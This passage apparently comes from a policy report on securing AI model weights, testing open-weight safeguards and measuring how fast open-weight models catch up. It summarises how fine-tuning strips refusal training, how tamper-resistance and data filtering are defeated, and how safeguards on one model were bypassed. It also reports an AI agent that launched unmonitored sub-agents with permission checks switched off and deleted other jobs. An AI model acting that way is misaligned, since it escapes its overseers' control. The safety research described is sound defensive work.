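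Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore organise their framework around compartmentalisation, which means limiting how many people and machines hold the complete idea. They regard the first two levels as basic security that most companies could adopt quickly. The third level adds formal classification of secrets, programmes to detect disloyal staff, divided networks and checks on suppliers. Levels 4 and 5 may require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, some of which may be impossible without a government's help. They advise companies that might one day need such protection to start planning the slow parts now, because these can take years.

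The researchers deliberately do not recommend a single level for everyone. A company could reasonably keep its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it thought thieves were mainly after the weights. But a regulator cannot ignore the methods, because very strong protection for one model will gain little time if the plans for making another are on hundreds of laptops.

The highest level of security for weights, level 5, now looks technically possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes purpose-built sites that run finished models at this level. The sites keep systems strictly separate and use links that physically carry data in only one direction. RAND concludes that developers could build them with existing technology and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. Because the sites would have limited connections, fixed software and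 few visitors, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be poorly suited to a popular chatbot. They also protect only the copies of the weights kept inside, and a developer that is still training or studying the same model has copies elsewhere.

### The security that companies report

According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designed its current protections for weights to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic believes that no frontier developer can currently stop insiders or states like these.

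The company lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone gets access to weights, and a list of the only programs allowed to run. It withheld caveats on six of them from the public version and did not reveal which six. This is a sensible precaution against thieves, but it also stops outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

Anthropic's stated aim is close to RAND's level 3. In early December, however, Mehta reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that security assessments had put both OpenAI and Anthropic below that level. This account is second-hand. It does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement, because level 3 covers insiders, whom Anthropic's aim covers only in part, and because a company can fall short of its own aim.

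The companies are well short of the security that Anthropic itself recommends. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the company's safety policy names RAND's level 4 as an industry standard, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to keep its weights "highly protected against most attackers". Most attackers are amateurs and criminals, so this goal could be met without protecting the weights from the states with the strongest reasons to steal a model. The company adds that it cannot promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

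In the roadmap, Anthropic wants to complete a major hardening of its internal systems by 1 July 2027, but considers it plausible that its AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but if the hardening is not among them, the model most worth stealing could exist before the defences meant to protect it.

In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, which should make it harder for a thief to hide other data among a model's answers.

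### No confirmed theft by 6 December 2026

As of 6 December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a complete set of weights from a leading developer's own systems. That day, *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), on the Israeli news site ynet, covered the same security assessments and still described theft as a possibility. RAND's 2024 study mentions one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly, but the developers of those models, LLaMA and Mistral, had given the weights to outsiders.

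In September 2026, security researchers from the firm Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI's systems and reach private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Private code may contain the sort of methods that RAND's newer study is about, but reaching it is not the same as taking a model's weights.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that spies have not stolen model weights. If only one theft in five would become public, a year without a public report should lower the estimated odds that a theft has happened by just a fifth. Developers may not notice a theft, and those that do may not have to report it, since California's law counts exfiltration as an incident only if it results in death or injury.

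*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives a reason to doubt that developers would notice weight theft. It describes how an employee started an AI agent on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent launched further agents with their permission checks switched off. The company's monitoring did not cover any of them. Anthropic found out because one agent deleted a large number of other jobs, apparently by mistake, which a competent spy would not do.

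### The Mythos Preview breach

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, so they could fix their software before others got similar tools. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a handful of people in a private chat group were using the model on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information that hackers had taken from another company to guess where the model was.

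Anthropic's later account differs in its details but appears to describe the same episode. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and got a key that let them use several models. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day. It found that nobody had accessed the weights.

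The group could send requests to Mythos Preview while Anthropic ran it, but the model itself had not leaked, despite the headline. When Anthropic cancelled the key, the group lost access, though it could keep any answers it had saved, including any attack code. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

Those two weeks were longer than the ten-day transfer in the compression example. If the group had copied the weights in that time, the 90-minute response would have protected future models but not Mythos Preview. The breach is therefore a worrying sign about detection, even though it ended well.

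David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, inferred that China must already have breached Mythos Preview because a random chat group had been able to reach it. A state could certainly have found a similar way to use the model, but the weights had separate protections, and the chat group's access is no evidence that anyone got past them.

Lindner also considered a breach almost inevitable once thousands of employees at the chosen companies had access. This is an argument for giving defenders early access through hosted models, because the developer can cancel a key if one of forty companies is careless with it. If a company were careless with its own copy of the weights, the developer could permanently lose control over who has them.

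### Duties before and after a theft

A security rule has to take effect before a model's weights are stolen, because a fine afterward can't undo the theft. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't solve the problem, even though companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property. Developers won't spend enough on security out of self-interest, because after a secret theft they still have their model and customers, while much of the harm falls on other people. Tighter security also slows their researchers down.

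The duty has to begin well before a dangerous model exists. Vetting staff and building secure sites can take years, so a law that demanded level 4 only after a model failed a safety test would come too late to protect that model. Legislators would have to base the standard on a forecast of what developers will soon be able to build, and companies would sometimes pay for protection their models turned out not to need.

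Some duties remain useful after a theft. Even late detection helps, because a regulator who knows about a theft can give defenders access to the model or speed up software patches. Detection during the transfer is much more useful if, as Brown and colleagues assume, part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole. Anthropic aims to have comprehensive central records of its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour.

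Under Anthropic's proposed federal framework (2026), the unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights is a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt. The developer's first report to the regulator should probably be confidential, because an immediate public announcement would alert the thief that the developer had noticed the theft, and might attract buyers. Other developers and likely victims still need to hear quickly, so the regulator needs a way to notify them privately.

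Attribution means working out whose model a copy is, where it came from and, if possible, who took it. Brown and colleagues tested a hidden watermark that records when and where a developer made a particular copy. Adding it to one layer of a model takes a fraction of a second, and they could still read it without error after ordinary further training. They did not test it against someone trying to remove it. Banerjee suggests training the model to respond to a secret phrase so the developer can recognise it even through a hosted service.

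Both methods need some access to the stolen copy. They work best against a thief who sells or publishes the model, and can help prosecutors or support sanctions. They are nearly useless against a state that keeps the model in its own data centre, unless a spy gains access to it. A watermark can show which data centre the copy was stolen from, but not, by itself, who stole it.

Protecting the next model is probably the most valuable of these duties. A stolen model gradually loses its advantage as others improve, unless the thief can use it to speed up their own research. Banerjee notes that a thief might get only one chance, because the victim would tighten its security afterwards, but would not be surprised if thieves got many. A developer that never detects the first theft has no particular reason to close the route, so the thief can use it again to steal the next model.

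## Experiments on protections built into the weights

A downloaded or stolen copy of a model's weights lacks the server-side safeguards but keeps any protection the developer built into the weights. A rule that influenced the model's training can therefore still affect every copy until someone undoes the protection.

### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

A developer who does not want a model to help with biological weapons can teach it to refuse such requests or keep it from learning the subject. Neither version gives ordinary users a useful answer, but a model that has only learned to refuse still has the knowledge in its weights. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they process vast amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and mainly changes how the model responds to certain requests.

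By 2023 researchers had shown that anyone who holds the weights can reverse refusal training with a small amount of further training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have since fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A regulator who counts refusals in the model as released therefore learns little about the versions people will be using a month later. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks in its cyber tests without any alteration, so it had few safeguards to remove.

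### Training a model to resist modification

Some researchers have tried to make protections harder to undo, a property they call tamper resistance. In a typical method, the developer modifies a copy of the model to remove its safeguards, as an attacker would, then adjusts the original so that the same modification would be less effective. The developer repeats this cycle many times. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented one such method, TAR, as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks they tried on it.

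Independent tests have been less encouraging. Casper and colleagues note that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When outsiders attack the defences, the best withstand only several hundred training steps (updates of the weights). One likely reason is that each method prepares the model for a narrow class of attacks, and an attacker can use a different kind.

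In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. None had more than 8 billion weights, and other researchers had specially hardened five of the models. For each combination of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. They ignored results in which the model lost more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a badly damaged model is of little use to a criminal. They scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, by how fully and convincingly it complied.

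Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The version hardened with TAR did slightly better than the same model without it, with a worst score 0.12 lower. But hardening had cut its general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. In early tests on larger models, one with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, so size offered no obvious protection. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

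Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks, but some worked against a deliberately weakened one. In the best case, a defence reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may be useful against careless or accidental changes, even though they do not stop a determined attacker.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a newer method, PATCHER, which did better in tests by its inventors, most of them at Tsinghua University. Earlier methods simulated only short attacks, because simulating a long one at every step of training takes too much compute. PATCHER simulates a long attack, records how the attack changed the weights, and reuses that record for many steps of defensive training.

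The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion weights. After hostile fine-tuning, the PATCHER version still gave harmful answers to between 16 and 71 per cent of test requests, depending on the attacker's data and the set of requests, compared with 25 to 76 per cent for a version given standard fine-tuning instead of PATCHER. The largest improvement was from 56 to 18 per cent, and one of the smallest was from 76 to 71. Even 16 per cent is high if the regulator is worried about a single very dangerous answer. TAR's good reputation also began with tests by its inventors, but it did worse than standard fine-tuning in the PATCHER comparison.

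### Filtering the training data

Hossain and colleagues tested only whether models would refuse, so their results do not apply to models that never learned the dangerous material. A developer can produce such a model by filtering that material out of the training data.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They first used a list of keywords to flag documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model.

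The team measured the result with questions on subjects such as virology, which stand in for weapons knowledge but are not very dangerous themselves. When the models were not shown a list of possible answers, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted relearning it for more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, another defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

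Ten thousand steps is less of an obstacle than it sounds. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker could reverse this filtering for under $100 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run a few thousand more at very little cost.

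Finding the right text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection of only fairly harmless material that, together with its test questions, had cost other researchers over $200,000 to make. O'Brien's team suggests that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something similar, and that a dangerous collection could be harder still. Nobody has established how good the text would have to be.

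However much effort it takes to restore a model's capability, only one group has to do it if that group then publishes the restored model. A state or terrorist group that wanted the capability for itself might keep its version private, and every other group would then have to repeat the effort.

### More precise filters

A filter that works on whole documents must either keep a dangerous paragraph or discard the harmless article around it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens from the training data. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology.

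The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents instead was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions but lost only a little ability in biology. Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the models that worry regulators are far larger than these.

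The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model had learned, not how hard it would be to teach. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned it on medical papers, it needed about 13 times as many tokens to catch up as a model that had gone through unlearning, a process meant to erase knowledge after training. That is a real gain, but an attacker can undo unlearning with so little training that 13 times as much may still be feasible.

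Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, tested data filtering on protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. They are relatively small, and developers usually publish their weights. The team trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion weights and removed viral proteins from the training data. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of those proteins, for a total of 4.8 per cent of the entries.

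Larger models normally predict the effects of mutations better. When viral proteins were filtered out of the training data, increasing model size produced only 36 per cent of the usual improvement on viral proteins, but 99 per cent on other proteins. Predictions about one family, the retroviruses, suffered most of the damage, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on any particular dangerous virus.

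The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences, most of which are public. The smallest model recovered almost immediately, and even the largest recovered after $47 to $79 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but the evidence for that is thin because they trained each model only once and studied a single design. They found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford had found the opposite in text models.

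Maiwald and colleagues conclude that society may also have to control access to the models or to the data that would restore them. Their results offer some support for data controls, because filtering out some virus families mostly affected predictions about those families. A model could not easily infer the missing material from its training data on other viruses. But nobody can recall viral sequences that are already public, so data controls would mainly help with data that laboratories have not yet released.

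Filtering can also hinder legitimate users, such as a vaccine researcher who needs the knowledge that the developer removed. Maiwald and colleagues describe a newer technique that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part before publishing the weights and host the complete model for trusted users.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

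These experiments mostly measure how long a protection lasts. A regulator also needs to know how dangerous the model would be without it. OpenAI tried to measure this before it published gpt-oss-120b, then its most capable open-weight model, in August 2025.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cyber attacks.

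OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

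The biology version improved a great deal, partly because it no longer refused. In OpenAI's own tests, it beat the company's hosted model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on all the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the biology version scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek-R1.

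Extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. It failed every exercise on a simulated network unless the testers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live network. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field, and the company released it.

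The comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to other open-weight models than it was, because Wallace and colleagues did not train the others for harm in the same way. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, since they had limited data, gave the model only simple tools, and did not try putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

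OpenAI had also roughly halved the material from several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way, and found no substantial difference in biology. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that reducing the material is much less effective than removing nearly all of it, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Either approach would satisfy a law that only required developers to "filter dangerous data".

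Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI's standard shifted with the other models available, and that the company applied it without external oversight. Outside experts advised on the tests, but OpenAI made the decision. Petropoulos and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests.

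Developers still rarely test open-weight models with the safeguards removed. In mid-2025, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues found no public sign that leading developers did so rigorously (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*). As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm as a test before release.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

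A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 biology questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper, and their filtered models answered well when given the summary. Circuit breaking made the models worse at this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

It is uncertain how much this helps an attacker. The researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the summary, and answering those is much easier than planning an experiment. They also point out that someone who can find the right papers could read them without the model. Casper and colleagues reply that human experts search more effectively than novices, so a model with knowledge of the field may also use a search engine more effectively than one without it. As far as they know, nobody has tested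 this directly in large models.

Filtering also seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs precise facts to explain a virology technique, but not to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request. It can pick up those habits from almost any large collection of text.

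Filtering training data is harder for cyber security than for biology. Repairing a software flaw takes much the same understanding as exploiting it, so a filter strict enough to prevent attacks might also remove knowledge that paying customers want. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two. The gpt-oss tests suggest that even removing every hacking manual may not be enough. Most of the model's failures came from poor use of time and tools, and fixing those problems for ordinary programmers will also make the model better at attacks.

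### What a test of an open-weight model should measure

AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates training-data curation and audits with full access to the model among the most important precautions for open-weight releases, and calls worst-case tests after hostile fine-tuning crucial. A testing rule should therefore apply to the model after people who did not invent its safeguards have made a determined attempt to modify it, and with search tools and relevant documents available.

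The rule also has to specify who is modifying the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that testers state six things about the assumed attacker in advance: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. If the rule covered only an attacker with a million dollars, present-day filtering would be judged almost worthless and developers would have little reason to do it. Covering only a student working for a weekend would leave out the people most likely to succeed. Testers could report what the model can do after modification at several levels of skill and spending, with and without specialist data.

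A good result would still not prove the model safe. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that such tests give only a lower bound on the worst case, because someone may later find a better attack. Computing power may also become cheaper, or someone may publish the missing data. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

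Finally, the rule should require testers to compare the new model with the substitutes already available, so that regulators can estimate marginal risk. Testers should modify the substitutes as thoroughly as the new model, or the new model will look riskier than it is. An attacker will choose whichever model is most useful after modification, so even careful filtering prevents little harm if an equally capable unfiltered model is free to download. Filtering is therefore most valuable in a model more capable than every other open-weight model.

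## Measurements of how fast capabilities spread

A filtered or well-guarded model protects the public only until someone can download another that is just as good. Since 2024, open-weight developers have typically matched leading hosted models after two to ten months, without any known theft of weights. Estimates vary mainly because researchers test different abilities and count from different dates.

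### How researchers measure the lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a hosted model's release and the release of an open-weight model of similar capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by counting back from the day a developer publishes a model's weights to the first day a publicly available hosted model had an equal or higher score on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By the same method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out.

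Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days even though neither model had changed. The lag is therefore shorter on release days than on an ordinary day.

The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by calculating the lag for each day and averaging the results. For January to May 2026, the average was four months. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the hosted model was significantly better. When it required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months. A regulator could use the first criterion to judge when a substitute might exist and the second to judge when one probably does.

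These methods measure past lags, but a regulator also needs to know how long the newest hosted model will stay ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June, GLM-5.2 matched a score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 already scored nine points higher, and the 3.4-month lag does not predict when an open-weight model would match it.

The two lags are equal only if hosted and open-weight models improve at the same speed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete, in human working time. The report estimates that hosted models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models. That length doubles every 5.5 months for hosted models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. At those rates, hosted models passed the current open-weight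 level about 4.4 months ago, but open-weight models need only another 3.1 months to reach the current hosted level. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up with hosted ones in about 11 months.

Such short trends are poor guides to the future. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a half-joking company blog post from June, extended a trend line through one index and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

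### AISI's cyber tests

The gap of four to seven months that AISI reported in July 2026 comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking codes. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, from technically minded beginners (18 tasks) to people with at least ten years' experience in cyber security (eight tasks). Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as the best hosted models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

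In the other test, "The Last Ones", each model tried the 32-step attack on a simulated company network ten times. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 before stalling. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in cyber ability. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going.

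In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The lag may really have shortened, but the newer estimate depends on only two open-weight models. It also does not show how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two hosted models that had made unusually large advances in April 2026.

### Why CAISI found a longer lag

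CAISI, the American testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. CAISI based the estimate on nine sets of questions and tasks in five equally weighted fields: cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

To combine the results, CAISI adapted a method that examiners use to compare students. It assigns each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit the results. The probability that the model completes the task is

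1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task were about 14 times as high.

On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and some were not public. On three mathematics competitions, V4-Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78. Developers can tune a model for published tests more easily than for private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, likewise found a lag of four to six months on public tests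 and eight to ten on private ones. DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4-Pro three to six months behind, according to the think tank CFR.

CAISI and AISI disagree less than it appears from their headline figures. Both ends of AISI's range come from GLM-5.2, a stronger model than V4-Pro that was released about two months later. On AISI's simulated network, V4-Pro was more than seven months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The cyber result is consistent with AISI's result on short tasks. A regulator therefore needs a separate lag estimate for each dangerous capability, and has much less evidence on biology than on cyber attacks.

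### Results from autumn 2026

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was a test of how quickly open-weight models could follow the April advances. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. During the delay, Z.ai tested and strengthened its safety controls and gave selected security partners access before the public. The lag is therefore two weeks shorter if measured to the announcement rather than to the release of the weights.

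Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, and GLM-5.3 came close to its level in exploit tests (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). The lag on this measure was only four to five months. GLM-5.3 may also be more useful to a criminal than Mythos Preview, because simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated tests.

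Anthropic has a commercial interest in making open-weight rivals look dangerous, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a large improvement. In the institute's evaluation, GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Broader tests put GLM-5.3 further behind the leading models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that in tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open-weight model but short of the leading models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. These results are compatible with Anthropic's if GLM-5.3 improved more at writing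 exploits than at the rest of an attack.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Five fields combined | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best on each day | General | 4, or 6 by the stricter criterion |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Nearly 7 |
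| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 at release, 3 by 3 December |

### Long tasks and unreleased models

Open-weight models tend to be closest to hosted ones on tests of knowledge and furthest behind on long tasks. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 89.3 per cent on a broad knowledge exam, compared with 89.8 for GPT-5. On hacking exercises that the models had to work through as agents, it scored 40, compared with 73.5 for GPT-5.

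Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If a model had an independent 99 per cent chance of completing each step, it would finish a 32-step attack about 72 per cent of the time. With a 95 per cent chance per step, it would finish only 19 per cent of the time. A regulator worried about autonomous attacks may therefore have longer to act than scores on short tests imply.

This extra time may be shrinking. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long attack scenarios on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Hosted models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 was solving some by the summer, although it was still far behind the best US models in joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI.

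Most of these comparisons also leave out models that developers have not released. Raschka counts only publicly available hosted models, so his index would not have included Mythos Preview while Anthropic restricted it to partners. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate may be too short because of this omission and because open-weight models do worse on private tests. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before release and an open-weight equivalent appears six months after release, only the developer and its customers have the capability during those nine months. A rule that covers internal use can apply for all nine months, including the first three, which a rule that starts at release would miss.

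### Hardware and running costs

Even after developers publish the weights of a leading model, most people cannot run it on their own machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Forkast (2026), and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large AI models. Assuming a rental price of $3 an hour per chip, 64 chips would cost about $4,600 a day. A company or a well-funded criminal group could pay that, but a hobbyist with a gaming computer could not run the model.

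Most people who want to use such a model can pay a hosting company, which spreads the cost of the hardware over many customers. AISI found that, at advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated networks cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The $1.19 figure makes V4-Pro look cheaper than it is for this purpose, because it did not get as far as the other models. But on short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

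Harder attacks cost more, though still not much for organised criminals. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could develop a serious attack on the Firefox browser with about $1,000 of computing.

Attackers who use a hosting company save money but give up some secrecy. Those who want to avoid all monitoring have to obtain enough hardware themselves. Hardware requirements therefore delay unmonitored use by people with little money more than they delay access to the capability.

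This delay is also temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of leading models within a year. If that still holds, a capability might reach a hosting company's paying customers after six months and people with a good home computer after twelve. However, the smaller models may not match the leading ones on long tasks.

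### How other developers catch up

A developer can catch up by doing its own work, copying a rival's outputs, using published methods or taking advantage of cheaper computing. These routes work at the same time, so closing one delays a substitute but does not prevent it. Commey's model reflects this by adding the rates of the routes.

Independent progress does not always require a new base model. Z.ai says on its page for *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Axios reports that Z.ai let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after publishing GLM-5.2, and found that the new model's cyber ability had developed faster than expected. A licensing rule that applied only to new large training runs might not have covered this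 upgrade.

Published research and cheaper computing also let more developers catch up. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that pace continues, a training run costing $200 million would cost $25 million two years later, even without cheaper chips. Developers who are behind get the full benefit only if they can learn the newer methods, so companies that keep those methods secret make catching up slower.

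Distillation requires access to a rival's model, because the developer uses that model's answers as training examples. This can save the developer much of the work of creating good examples. The White House accused foreign developers of unauthorised distillation in a memorandum of 23 April 2026. Its science adviser made a similar accusation against Moonshot in July, and American security agencies issued a warning in September.

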